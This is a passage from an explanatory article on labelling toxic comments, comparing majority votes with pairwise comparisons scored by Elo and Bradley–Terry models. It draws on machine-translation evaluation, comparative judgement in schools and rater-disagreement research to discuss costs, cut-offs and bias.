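Toxicity is probably closer to the tricky phrases than to product reviews, where the reviewer's opinion is nearly a matter of fact and most reviewers make it clear. When Han and colleagues had workers use the slider to rate replies in conversations, the workers' ratings correlated at only about 0.3. They did not try best–worst scaling on those replies, so it is not known whether it would have done better.

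### Why machine translation went back to scores

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has people judge competing translation systems every year, and it has switched between scores and rankings more than once. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) trace the changes in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. In 2006, judges scored translations on five-point scales for fluency and accuracy. In 2007, they ranked five translations at a time, because the organisers wanted better agreement. In 2016, WMT switched to direct assessment, in which a judge scores one translation at a time from 0 to 100.

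The objections to ranking were mostly practical. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, point out that judges can rank every system's translation of a sentence, but not of a long document. If each judge sees only some of the translations, the organisers need a statistical model to correct for some systems facing stronger competitors than others, and its scores are harder to interpret than a plain average. Average ranks are simpler, but they do not show whether any of the translations are good.

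This doesn't mean that judges ranked translations less consistently than they scored them. WMT also averages each system's scores over many passages, so errors in single scores largely cancel, whereas the newspaper has to decide about each comment separately, usually from a handful of judgements.

From 2021, WMT had expert translators mark every error and its severity, then calculated a score from the errors. Song and colleagues tested whether seeing two translations side by side would improve this method. Professional translators judged Chinese-to-English and English-to-German news translations in three ways. For any given document, the same three translators did all three kinds of judging. The table shows how well they agreed (Krippendorff's alpha) on which of two translations was better.

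| Task | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Mark errors in one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Mark errors in two translations side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Choose the better of two, without marking errors | 0.238 | 0.240 |

Choosing the better of two translations, the task most like pairwise comparison of comments, hardly improved agreement. Song and colleagues write that working side by side did not significantly raise agreement among experts. They suspect that choosing without marking errors is demanding because the translator has to weigh accuracy against style for two texts at once. In both side-by-side tasks, agreement was highest on the shortest passages, which fits that explanation.

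The clearest benefit of showing translations together was more consistent marking. When two Chinese–English translations shared an error, translators marked it the same way 27 per cent of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68 per cent of the time if they saw them together. For English–German, the figure rose from 45 to 79 per cent. Practice may have contributed, because the translators had done the separate marking a year earlier.

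Choosing the better of two translations cost about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time. The two methods put nine of the ten pairs of systems in the same order. In the tenth pair, error marking separated the systems but choosing did not, partly because translators often called the two translations equal.

Zouhar and colleagues combine the two approaches by showing judges several translations together and having them score each one from 0 to 100, so a plain average is enough to rank the systems. In their experiment, professional translators scored ten Japanese versions of the same English material, nine by machines and one by a human, with one to four versions on the screen at a time.

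| Versions on screen | Time per passage | Gap between two translators' scores | Gap between one translator's repeated scores | Errors marked per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 s | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 s | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 s | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 s | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

The researchers recommend showing three translations on the same screen. Doing so cut the time by 31 per cent and brought different translators' scores closer together, although individual translators were no more consistent with themselves. Translators also marked fewer errors, which probably accounts for some of the time saved. Contrast effects were small, with a translation scoring about half a point lower out of 100 when it appeared with a stronger one.

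Better instructions helped almost as much as the side-by-side display. In a smaller test with one translation on the screen, Zouhar and colleagues added a tutorial and described what each range of scores meant. The gap between translators fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. A team unhappy with its ratings could try this before switching to comparisons.

WMT's judges still gave scores in 2026. *In the Blind* (2026), which analyses the released data, counts 102,060 items that judges had marked for errors. *Pearmut* (2026), a paper on software for judging translations, cites the organisers' paper on the 2026 contest, which has "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale" in its title. The title suggests that WMT has returned to showing translations side by side while keeping the scores.

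### Why agreement does not make a label valid

Nearly all these experiments measure agreement, which is how similarly different people judge the same items. A label is valid if it measures the quality it is meant to measure. Kiritchenko and Mohammad relied on agreement because nobody knows how positive a phrase truly is. They argue that if separate groups of raters produce similar scores, we can be confident that the scores capture the truth.

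Agreement between groups of raters shows that their scores are accurate only if the raters' errors are random. Two groups of raters who share a prejudice will agree on the wrong scores. Asking people which of two comments is longer would produce better agreement than asking which is more toxic, but the scores would measure length.

In machine translation, according to Song and colleagues, direct assessment gives reliable scores when a translation receives 15 or more judgements. Yet as translation systems improved, the method wrongly ranked high-quality human translations below machine output. WMT responded by having experts judge each passage in context.

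A change of method can also change what people judge. In the Japanese test, the human translation ranked fifth out of ten when translators saw one version at a time, and third when they saw three or four. The scores were close, so the difference in rank could be due to chance. If it isn't, we can't use the agreement figures to decide which result to believe. Seeing the versions together may have helped translators notice mistakes that are easy to miss in smooth machine prose, or it may have drawn their attention to differences that readers would never notice.

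For the 83 positive phrases with negations, the correlation between best–worst scores and ratings was −0.05. Given how consistent each method was with itself, the correlation should have been about 0.5 if both measured the same thing, even with noise in the ratings. People seem to have understood the two questions differently. Best–worst scaling gave more repeatable answers, but they are not necessarily a better measure of how positive "nothing wrong" sounds in ordinary use. Ratings and rankings of chatbot replies also often disagree, even when the same people give both.

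Averaged ratings can be useful even when individual raters agree poorly. The translators in the side-by-side tests agreed only slightly better than chance on single passages, but their averages ranked the systems almost identically under all three methods. Agreement still limits how accurate scores can be, because scores that change greatly with each new group of raters cannot closely track toxicity or anything else.

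Testing validity requires evidence from outside the ratings, such as the reviewers' own stars in *Baby Bear*. The painting study had a weaker check of this kind. Experts discussed the paintings and sorted them into high, medium and low quality. When the researchers took one painting from each group, the rankings from comparisons matched the experts' order 92 per cent of the time, and those from ratings matched it 86 per cent of the time. This is modest support for comparisons because the experts' groups were also based on opinion.

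For a better test, the newspaper could ask several hundred readers to judge 100 comments, then give two small groups of raters equal paid time, one to vote on the comments and the other to compare them. The better method would be the one whose results came closer to the readers' average. A reader survey that used only votes or only comparisons could favour the method it used. Asking some readers to compare comments and others to score them would show whether the result depends on how readers were asked.

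## How many comparisons are needed, and how do scores become labels?

With three votes per comment, majority voting on 1,000 comments takes 3,000 votes. The workload for pairwise comparison is harder to estimate, because N items form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. The newspaper's five comments make only ten pairs, but 1,000 comments make 499,500, and 10,000 make almost 50 million.

Raters don't need to compare every possible pair. Elo and Bradley–Terry estimate one score per item, so 1,000 comments have 1,000 unknown scores, however many pairs they form. Once raters have consistently put D above C and C above A, the scores predict that D will beat A, and asking about that pair adds little information.

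### What N log N growth means

Suppose the newspaper has ranked 1,000 comments and wants to insert one more. It compares the new comment with the middle one, which rules out half the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Ten comparisons are enough, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves a single position. With 2,000 comments, it takes eleven. Building the whole list of 1,000 this way takes about 9,000 comparisons if every answer is right. For a list of N comments, the number of comparisons needed to insert each one grows with the logarithm of N, so the total grows roughly as N log N.

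Narimanzadeh and colleagues claim that random comparisons scored with Elo follow the same rule, with the number of comparisons needed to keep the f1 score constant growing in proportion to N log N, where N is the number of items. Going from 1,000 items to 2,000 would then multiply the number of comparisons by 2.2, whereas judging every pair would multiply it by four.

Their evidence comes from graphs of the f1 score against the number of comparisons, with a separate curve for each set size. When they divided the number of comparisons by N log N, the curves fell on top of one another, both in the simulation and in their Twitter data. They have no analytical proof, and the sorting argument does not supply one, because it relies on choosing each pair based on earlier answers.

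The rule may overestimate how many comparisons labelling needs. By the earlier formula for exact numbers, the error in an item's score depends on N/n, so a fixed number of comparisons per item should give the same accuracy at any size. Exact order requires more because neighbouring items get closer together as the pool grows, but a yes-or-no label doesn't require exact order. The Twitter data can't easily show which rule is right, because the logarithm rises by only 24 per cent between 20 and 41 items. It rises by 86 per cent between 41 and 1,000, so using the logarithmic rule instead of a fixed number per item would nearly double the comparisons in a large project.

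### The Twitter pilot

Narimanzadeh and colleagues ran their Twitter experiment mainly to study this growth. The 41 conversations dated from February 2019 to September 2021. Each had at least three participants and opened with a tweet that contained a common climate keyword or hashtag. Raters saw up to five direct replies to the opening tweet, plus the replies to those, in random order. No rater could do more than 50 comparisons, so at least 33 people must have taken part.

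Two raters judged each of the 820 pairs, making 1,640 tasks at $0.20 each, or $328 in wages. The researchers expected a comparison to take about a minute, which would have paid $12 an hour. The median time was 44.5 seconds, which works out to about $16 an hour, but this figure comes from only eight workers who reviewed the job on a website.

To measure accuracy, the researchers first calculated Elo scores from all 1,640 answers and labelled a conversation controversial if it scored above the median. They then drew random samples of the answers, recalculated the scores, and used an f1 score to measure how well the new labels matched the original ones. This measures how consistent the method is with itself. Agreement is bound to rise as the samples grow, because larger samples contain more of the full set. The f1 score would have risen even if the raters had all mistaken long conversations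 for controversial ones.

For a stricter test, the researchers could calculate one set of scores from the first answer to each pair and another from the second, then check how often the resulting labels agree. The two sets of scores would share no answers, but the test would still miss any mistake that all raters share.

### What 1,000 conversations would cost

From the pilot, Narimanzadeh and colleagues estimate that labelling 1,000 conversations with an f1 score of 0.8 would take close to 16,000 comparisons. When half the items are positive, an f1 score of 0.8 means that about one label in five is wrong, in this case by the standard of the full set of comparisons. At the pilot's wage, the options look like this:

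| Plan for 1,000 conversations | Tasks | Cost at $0.20 each |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair once | 499,500 | $99,900 |
| Comparisons, N log N growth | 16,000 | $3,200 |
| Comparisons, growth in proportion to N | 8,600 | $1,720 |
| Three votes per conversation | 3,000 | $600 |

The third row follows from the second. If 1,000 conversations need 16,000 comparisons under N log N growth, then 41 conversations need about 350, or 8.6 comparisons per conversation. At that same ratio, 1,000 conversations would need 8,600 comparisons.

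Collecting three votes per conversation would take less than a fifth as many judgements as 16,000 comparisons, and would save even more time if voting on one conversation takes half as long as reading two. But nobody collected votes on these conversations, so the f1 score of the resulting labels is unknown and could be well below 0.8.

As a rough estimate from the rater model, if 16 comparisons per conversation leave one label in five wrong, perception ambiguity must be between 2 and 3, compared with 0.5 in the simulation. Raters would then be seeing very different amounts of disagreement in the same conversation. With that much ambiguity and the simulation's threshold diversity, a majority of three votes would be right only about two-thirds of the time. Reaching 80 per cent would take about 17 votes per conversation, almost the same number of tasks as the comparisons. The cheaper method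 would then be the one with the lower price per task, but the pilot measured that price for only one of the methods.

Schools have more experience with deciding how many comparisons to collect. In comparative judgement, teachers compare pupils' essays in pairs and a Bradley–Terry model turns the results into marks. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, report that the largest platform, No More Marking, normally asks a school with 100 essays for 1,000 comparisons, so that each essay appears 20 times. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets from several fields and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally sufficient. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a dataset with a similar ratio, 13,952 comparisons for 1,271 arguments.

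Under all these rules, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to N, and 1,000 conversations would need at most about 11,000. But the rules come mostly from projects that wanted a reliable scale, and judging essays may be easier or harder than judging arguments on Twitter. Narimanzadeh and colleagues advise first running a pilot that compares every pair in a small sample, then setting the budget based on how accuracy rises with the number of comparisons. This is sensible, provided the pilot also includes some votes.

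### Choosing which pairs to show

Random pairing is the simplest method, but it spends money on comparisons between unevenly matched items. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in one comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first item wins. Comparing evenly matched items therefore gives about three times as much information as comparing items with odds of ten to one, and about 25 times as much as comparing items with odds of 99 to one.

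Adaptive pairing uses the results so far to match items with similar scores. In a Swiss tournament, for example, the first round is random, and each later round pairs items that have won about equally often. Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, tested adaptive pairing on simulated texts with varying degrees of slanted wording. They gave 1,000 texts true scores from 1 to 1,000, and set the noise so that a judge would correctly order two texts 90 points apart about 80 per cent of the time. In some runs, they also shifted how the judge saw 50 or 200 of the texts. Pairing texts with similar scores consistently beat random pairing, and Bradley–Terry scores were always closer to the true order than Elo scores were.

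They also looked for cheaper procedures. One dropped the highest and lowest texts after eight rounds and kept comparing the middle. Another replaced pairs with lists of ten texts, which the judge ranked from most to least slanted. The last column shows the correlation with the true order:

| Procedure | Cost, in comparisons | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 rounds of pairs | 12,000 | 0.92 |
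| 24 rounds, dropping the extremes | 4,759 | 0.89 |
| Three rounds of ten-text lists | 1,500 | 0.93 |

Ranking a list of ten texts settles the order of 45 pairs, which makes lists look efficient. Haak and Schaer count each list as five comparisons because it contains five times as much text as a pair. This makes sense for the language models they used as judges when they moved on to real texts, since the cost of running a model depends largely on how much it reads. They suggest that it is also a reasonable estimate of human effort, but this is doubtful because a person who sorts ten texts by comparing two at a time needs about 22 decisions. At that rate, the 300 lists would take about 6,600 decisions, which is just over half of 12,000 rather than an eighth.

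Sorting methods are adaptive too. Bergström and Tärnåsen (2023), in *Rank-based annotation system for subjective assessments in supervised learning*, tried four ways of ranking images when the answers are noisy. One was merge sort, which repeatedly joins short sorted lists into longer ones. It needs few comparisons, but a single wrong answer can misplace an image because merge sort doesn't repeat comparisons. The most promising was TrueSkill, a rating system that treats each score as uncertain and updates it with every answer. When four hospital experts used TrueSkill to rank lung scans by how thick the airway walls looked, they agreed with each other more than when they rated each scan on its own.

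A third approach is to compare each new comment only with a fixed reference set whose order is already known. With 31 reference comments, five comparisons are enough to find a new comment's place by repeated halving, so 1,000 comments take 5,000 comparisons. The newspaper can also score tomorrow's comments without rescoring today's. But wrong answers accumulate. If each answer is right 85 per cent of the time, all five are right only 44 per cent of the time, though a mistake in a late step moves the comment only slightly. Asking three raters at each step would reduce the errors but raise the total to 15,000 comparisons. An error in a reference comment's own position would affect every comment placed near it, so the reference comments should be judged more times than any others.

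### Why adaptive pairing can inflate reliability

Schools took up adaptive pairing because it seemed to give very reliable marks from few comparisons. They usually measured this with scale separation reliability, the estimated share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences:

SSR = (variance of scores − average squared standard error) / variance of scores

If the scores have a variance of 4 and the average squared standard error is 1, the scale separation reliability (SSR) is 0.75. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can greatly inflate the SSR, producing values above 0.8 even from random data, where the true reliability is zero.

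For example, suppose all essays are equally good, so every comparison is a coin flip, and one essay happens to win its first four. It then wins eight of its next 16. With random pairing, it has won 12 out of 20 against average essays, which puts it 70 Elo points above average. With adaptive pairing, its later opponents are other lucky essays, which the system already rates about 200 points above average, so winning half of those comparisons puts it about 235 points above average. It rarely meets lower-rated essays, so it has little chance to lose to them and drop back. The same process pushes unlucky essays down. The scores spread out, and the formula counts most of that spread as real differences in quality.

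Hamilton and Tawn report that the platform Digital Assess made its pairing less adaptive, and No More Marking stopped investigating an adaptive scheme, because of concerns about inflated reliability. They regard this as a loss because adaptive pairing collects more information per comparison. They traced part of the reliability problem to the penalty that keeps scores from becoming infinite.

The most common penalty in school assessments adjusts the number of wins for an item with w wins in m comparisons by

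ε(1 − 2w/m)

where ε is usually 0.3. Adaptive pairing brings most items close to winning half their comparisons, so w/m is near 0.5 and the penalty almost vanishes, even for items with extreme scores. An alternative uses an item's average estimated chance of beating all the others in place of w/m, so it still pulls back an item that has won half its comparisons against strong opponents. In simulations with 100 items and 20 rounds, all four penalties that Hamilton and Tawn tried greatly reduced bias under random pairing, but only this alternative did so under Swiss pairing. They also propose a bootstrap correction, which substantially removed the remaining bias.

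Kinnear and colleagues found that SSR can be used as a measure of agreement between raters, but they recommend a threshold of 0.8 rather than the usual 0.7. The higher threshold gives little protection when pairing is adaptive, since Bramley and Wheadon got values above 0.8 from random data. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) argues for measures based directly on the uncertainty of each item's rank. For the newspaper, the simplest safeguard is to leave some random pairs out of the scoring and check how well the scores predict their results. If the predicted wins are much more lopsided than the actual ones, the scores are too spread out.

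### Where to put the cut-off

Even a perfect ranking isn't enough to tell which comments are toxic. Suppose that 50 of the newspaper's 1,000 comments are toxic, and that it labels as toxic every comment whose Elo score is above average. If about half the comments score above average, the newspaper will label about 500 comments toxic, and about 450 of those labels, or about 90 per cent, will be wrong. More comparisons wouldn't reduce these errors, because the ranking is already correct.

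| Method | Labelled toxic | Actually toxic | f1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking, cut-off at the average | 500 | 50 | 0.18 |
| Perfect ranking, cut-off below the top 50 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Three votes, each right 90% of the time | 75 | 49 | 0.78 |

Three imperfect votes produce much more accurate labels than the perfect ranking with the wrong cut-off, because each vote, unlike a comparison, contains some information about where the rater thinks toxicity begins.

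Narimanzadeh and colleagues avoid the problem in their simulation by defining a positive item as one above the average and setting the Elo cut-off at the average too. They label their Twitter data the same way, using the median instead of the average. The reported f1 scores therefore apply to projects that want to split a pool in half or already know where to set the cut-off.

Haak and Schaer used the starting score as the cut-off on 3,673 real news sentences, which experts had labelled as biased or unbiased. It worked well when a language model ranked the sentences in lists of ten, with an F1 score, averaged over both labels, of 0.81, compared with 0.79 when the same model labelled sentences directly. But the precision, recall and accuracy they report imply that about 49 per cent of the sentences were biased, so the starting score, which is also the average score, happened to be close to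 the right cut-off. They leave the choice of a better cut-off to future work.

If the newspaper knows that 5 per cent of its comments are toxic, it can label the top 5 per cent as toxic. Bergström and Tärnåsen similarly divided a ranking of lung scans into four categories, using the proportions experts had produced when rating the scans directly. This works as long as the proportions hold for the items being ranked. A newspaper that always labelled the top 5 per cent of 1,000 daily comments would label 50 as toxic whether 200 were toxic or none were.

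Re-estimating the share each time takes many votes. If the newspaper takes a random sample of 200 comments and finds that ten are toxic, the true share could easily be from about 2 to 8 per cent, even if every label in the sample is right. The cut-off could therefore fall anywhere between the 20th and the 80th comment.

### Using anchors and a few votes

Anchors make better use of absolute judgements by tying them to particular scores. If 20 raters split evenly on whether a comment is toxic, that comment lies near their average threshold for toxicity, so its Elo score can serve as the cut-off. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* similarly used rated paintings to put its comparison scores on a five-point scale.

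One anchor is not enough to place the cut-off accurately. With the simulation's default settings, an even split among 20 raters locates it to within about 0.2 standard deviations of the comments' toxicity. Where only 5 per cent of comments are toxic, an error of that size would make the newspaper label about 33 or 74 comments instead of 50. With ten such anchors, each judged by different raters, the typical error falls to 0.06 standard deviations, and the newspaper would label between about 44 and 57 comments.

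Comments that split raters evenly are easier to find after the ranking than before it. The newspaper could take 20 comments spaced through the top 200, ask 20 raters whether each one is toxic, and find the score at which the share of "toxic" votes crosses one half. This takes 400 votes, a small addition to 10,000 comparisons. Narimanzadeh and colleagues cite a 2013 proposal by Ye and Doermann in which the results so far determine the next batch of both comparisons and absolute judgements.

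These votes again depend on people's differing thresholds, but the differences do much less harm than in majority voting because a single cut-off for the whole pool can use the thresholds of everyone who voted. If thresholds have a standard deviation of 1, the average of three typically differs from the population average by 0.58, and the average of 40 by 0.16. But the remaining error is the same for every comment. If the cut-off is too low, the newspaper will wrongly label many borderline comments and miss very few that should be labelled.

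The comments put to a vote should also include some that are obviously harmless and some that are obviously vile. Raters who see only borderline comments may start comparing them with each other, calling the worst toxic and the rest acceptable, instead of judging each one on its own.

Further comparisons should also concentrate near the cut-off, because a comment far above or below it will keep its label even if its score is somewhat wrong. Haak and Schaer's cheaper procedure, which drops the extremes and compares the middle, suits a cut-off near the median. With 5 per cent of comments toxic, the newspaper's cut-off is far from the median, so it should drop the milder comments early and keep comparing those around 50th place.

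Editors can also choose the anchors themselves. They might pick ten comments that are just bad enough to remove and use the average score of those comments as the cut-off. The labels would then follow the newspaper's policy instead of its raters' average threshold. The raters would still decide which comments are worse than the editors' examples.

### Linking separate batches

A cut-off found for one batch of comments can't be reused for the next. If every comment starts at 1400, each batch averages 1400, whether the comments come from gardening articles or election coverage. A comment that scores 1500 in the gardening batch could be much milder than one that scores 1400 in the election batch.

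Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, ran into this when they used Elo as one way of grading 1,174 people's answers to a business problem. The business problem had three versions, and an AI judge compared answers only within each version. To put the scores on one scale, the researchers measured each score relative to the average and spread of the control group's scores on that version. This is reasonable because they had assigned people to versions at random, so the groups should have been about equally able. The newspaper can't use the same method because it can't assume that its readers are equally toxic every week.

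Shared items solve the problem without that assumption. Suppose ten comments appear in both batches and average 1500 in the first but 1350 in the second. The comments have not changed, so the other comments in the second batch must be more toxic, and adding 150 points to all the second batch's scores puts both batches on the same scale. Exam boards use the same method with the Rasch model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry. *Exploring the use of Rasch modelling in "common content" items* explains that questions from two different tests can be compared if a third question appears in both. *The developmental English Lexicon Project (d-ELP)* used 99 shared words this way to place nearly 10,000 words on one scale of reading difficulty, although each child read only some of them.

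Linking batches through only a few shared comments leaves some error. If each of the ten has a typical error of 50 points in each batch, the estimated shift between batches is off by about 22 points. If each week is linked only to the week before, these errors build up, and after a year the typical error would be around 160 points. Using the same reference comments every week avoids this, although the newspaper will need to replace some as slang and news change. Fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to all batches at once is better than adding a fixed number of points, because the model gives more weight to shared comments with more comparisons.

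The shared comments should range from mild to vile, because batches can differ in the spread of their scores as well as in the average. Careless raters, for example, will produce scores that are closer together. If the shared comments span 600 points in one batch and 300 in the other, adding the same number to every score in one batch will not line them up.

Narimanzadeh and colleagues suggest a cheaper way to link two sets of scores, for example to find which climate tweets are more toxic than ordinary tweets from the same month. Raters first score the two groups separately. The researchers then take the five ordinary tweets closest to their group's average and place each one in the climate ranking. Raters compare it with the middle climate tweet, then with the middle tweet of the half where it belongs, and so on until its position is found. The five positions show where the ordinary average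 falls among the climate tweets. With 1,000 climate tweets, this takes about 50 comparisons. Each position depends on about ten single answers, any of which could be wrong, so it would be worth paying several raters to repeat the search.

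## What happens to disagreement among raters?

A cut-off gives every comment one label, however much the raters disagreed about it. This does little harm when raters differ only in degree. But raters sometimes split into groups that see the same comment in opposite ways, and a single label or score cannot show this.

### Drivers and cyclists

Suppose 60 per cent of the newspaper's readers drive to work and 40 per cent cycle. The article on cycle lanes attracts three new comments: F jokes about running over cyclists, G calls the mayor a clown, and H jokes about slashing drivers' tyres. Everyone within a group perceives the comments identically, and all readers call a comment toxic from 5 upwards. With many raters and random pairs, the results are:

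| | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity perceived by drivers (60%) | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Toxicity perceived by cyclists (40%) | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Average perception | 4.4 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Share of "toxic" votes | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Majority label | Not toxic | Not toxic | Toxic |
| Share of comparisons won | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Elo score | 1353 | 1400 | 1447 |

When drivers outnumber cyclists among the raters and the two groups disagree, the majority labels and the Elo ranking both match the drivers' views. The cyclists' answers only narrow the gaps between the Elo scores. Adding more raters in the same proportions would only make this outcome more certain.

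Elo even ranks F as less toxic than G, although 40 per cent of readers call F toxic and nobody calls G toxic. The drivers find G only slightly worse than F, but Elo counts a small difference in a comparison as much as a large one.

The vote share keeps more information because it shows that many readers object to F. It doesn't show who they are, and a mildly rude comment could get the same 40 per cent if readers' thresholds varied. The Elo scores are just as ambiguous. H leads F by 94 points, but the lead could be the same if all the readers found the two comments about equally toxic and wavered between them.

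The raw answers can show whether readers are divided or merely unsure. Here, everyone who puts H above G also puts G above F. If readers were merely unsure, those who put H above G would be no more likely than others to put G above F. But Elo scores don't take into account who gave each answer, so they don't show this pattern.

### When the average fits nobody

Narimanzadeh and colleagues assume that perceptions of a comment follow a bell curve because a comment has many features. That argument fails when one feature outweighs the others and raters disagree about how much it matters. Whether a joke targets the reader's own group could easily be such a feature. Perceptions of F then cluster at 2 and 8, with none near the average of 4.4.

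When opinions form two clusters, as in an earlier example, the comment with the higher average can lose most of its comparisons. On a bell curve, half the population lies on each side of the average, so the comment with the higher average wins most of the time. Two clusters of unequal size can put more than half the population on one side. Given F's average and spread, the earlier formula predicts that F will beat G in 55 per cent of comparisons, but F wins only 40 per cent. This error is a bias, so more comparisons would not remove it.

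The simulation in the 2023 study could not reveal this problem because its raters never formed groups. Comparisons use every rater's answers, as Narimanzadeh and colleagues point out, but nobody can recover the cyclists' opinion from the scores.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

When raters form two groups, each with a fixed ranking, the larger group wins every pair. With three points of view, the results may fit no ranking at all. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe compare an insult, a threat and a slur:

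| | Most toxic | Middle | Least toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Insult | Threat | Slur |
| Ben | Threat | Slur | Insult |
| Chloe | Slur | Insult | Threat |

If three people compare an insult, a threat and a slur in pairs, the insult may beat the threat by two votes to one, the threat beat the slur, and the slur beat the insult. This cycle is called Condorcet's paradox. It can occur even when each person's choices are consistent, so excluding careless raters would not remove it.

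No set of single scores can reproduce these results. If the insult scores above the threat and the threat above the slur, the insult must also score above the slur, but it lost that comparison. Each comment won three of its six comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score, as it would if the raters had called every pair equal. One pass of Elo might produce a ranking, but only because of the order in which the results came.

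Yes-or-no votes cannot produce a cycle, because each comment gets its own share of "toxic" votes and shares can always be ranked. But the votes don't show how a rater would order two comments they gave the same label. Cycles may also be a minor problem in practice. In the tests on chess, tennis and chatbots described earlier, models that allowed for cycles usually predicted no better than simple scores.

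### Scores follow average win rates

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when "hidden context" affects raters' answers, the Bradley–Terry model's single score per item ranks items by their Borda count, which is an item's average chance of beating the others. Hidden context is anything that influences a rater but is not included in the scoring method, such as whether the rater drives or cycles. The Borda count is named after a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival a voter ranks lower.

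The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a small penalty on extreme scores, and no restriction on the score each item can take. The ranking matches the Borda count because, leaving the penalty aside, the fitted scores make each item's expected number of wins equal its actual number. A higher score means more expected wins, so when all items face the same opponents equally often, an item that wins more often must have a higher score. With few comparisons or uneven pairing, the ranking matches the Borda count only roughly.

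The Borda count can disagree with the majority. Suppose the newspaper replaces F with J, a crude insult that everybody perceives as a 6. Drivers now rank the comments H, J, G from most to least toxic, and cyclists rank them J, G, H.

| | G | H | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average perception | 4.0 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Average win rate | 20% | 60% | 70% |
| Fitted score | 1239 | 1454 | 1507 |

H beats each of the other comments 60 per cent of the time, yet J gets the highest score because it beats G every time. If the newspaper compared only H and J, H would lead by 70 points. Adding G, which nobody calls toxic, puts J ahead by 53. The order of two comments can therefore depend on which other comments are in the pool.

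In this example, the Borda count agrees with the average perceptions, unlike the majority. But if drivers perceived H as a 10 instead of an 8, its average would rise to 6.8, above J's, without changing any comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Numerical ratings can recover it, provided that a 10 means the same to every rater.

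They also prove that the score order matches the order of the averages if perceptions scatter independently and in the same way around every item's average. The 2023 simulation meets this condition, but the newspaper's readers do not, because their perceptions of H are far apart and their perceptions of G are identical.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The minority who need the grant would benefit greatly from hearing about it, but comparisons do not record how much an answer matters to each person. Taking strength of preference into account would help those students, though the researchers warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences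 could also be dangerous.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. Drivers who want H at the top could falsely say that G is worse than J, which lowers J's average win rate. If slightly more than a third of the drivers did this, H would overtake J. Narimanzadeh and colleagues expect little tactical answering on innocuous tasks but acknowledge that it may matter for politically sensitive topics.

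### Weighting raters by reliability

One response to disagreement is to give some raters more influence than others. The classic method comes from medicine, where doctors who take the same patient's history may record different answers. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates without knowing the true answers.

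For toxicity votes, the calculation can use the majority labels as a first guess. It estimates how often each rater says "toxic" about comments that seem toxic and about comments that don't, then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each comment is toxic. It repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

The result can overrule a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), which translates easily to toxicity. Suppose 20 per cent of comments are toxic, and three raters vote on one of them:

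| Rater | Says "toxic" if the comment is toxic | Says "toxic" if it is not | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% | Toxic |
| Second | 65% | 30% | Toxic |
| Third | 90% | 20% | Not toxic |

Multiplying the probabilities gives:

- toxic: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
- not toxic: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The chance that the comment is toxic is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11 per cent, despite the two "toxic" votes. The chance is low partly because toxic comments are rare, but even if half of all comments were toxic, it would be only 34 per cent.

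This method handles some kinds of disagreement well. A rater who says "toxic" 90 per cent of the time, whatever the comment, has no effect on the result. The method also allows for raters with high thresholds, like Chloe. Even a rater who always gives the wrong answer is useful, since the model learns to reverse that person's votes.

For comparisons, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, add an ability θ for each rater k to the Bradley–Terry formula:

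P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θₖ(R_A − R_B)))

A rater with high ability nearly always picks the higher-scored item, and one with an ability of zero is equally likely to pick either. A rater with negative ability tends to pick the lower-scored item. Liu and colleagues call such raters anomalous and suggest warning them or excluding their answers. They also suggest that websites could pay raters in proportion to their ability.

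Reversing the sign of every score and every ability leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the formula alone does not determine which side is right. When Liu and colleagues fitted the model five times without a constraint to prevent this reversal, two runs appear to have produced one ranking and three the reverse. They fix the direction by making the abilities add up to 1, which amounts to assuming that most raters answer responsibly.

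In a test on 4,321 Chatbot Arena votes from 42 people who had each voted at least 50 times, am-ELO predicted votes only slightly better than ordinary Elo. The benefit was clearer when some raters' votes were deliberately randomised, reversed or turned into ties. The ties hardly affected any method, but with the other changes am-ELO cut the inconsistency in the rankings to 30 per cent of the level under ordinary Elo. It also identified the raters whose votes had been altered with an F1 score of about 0.9.

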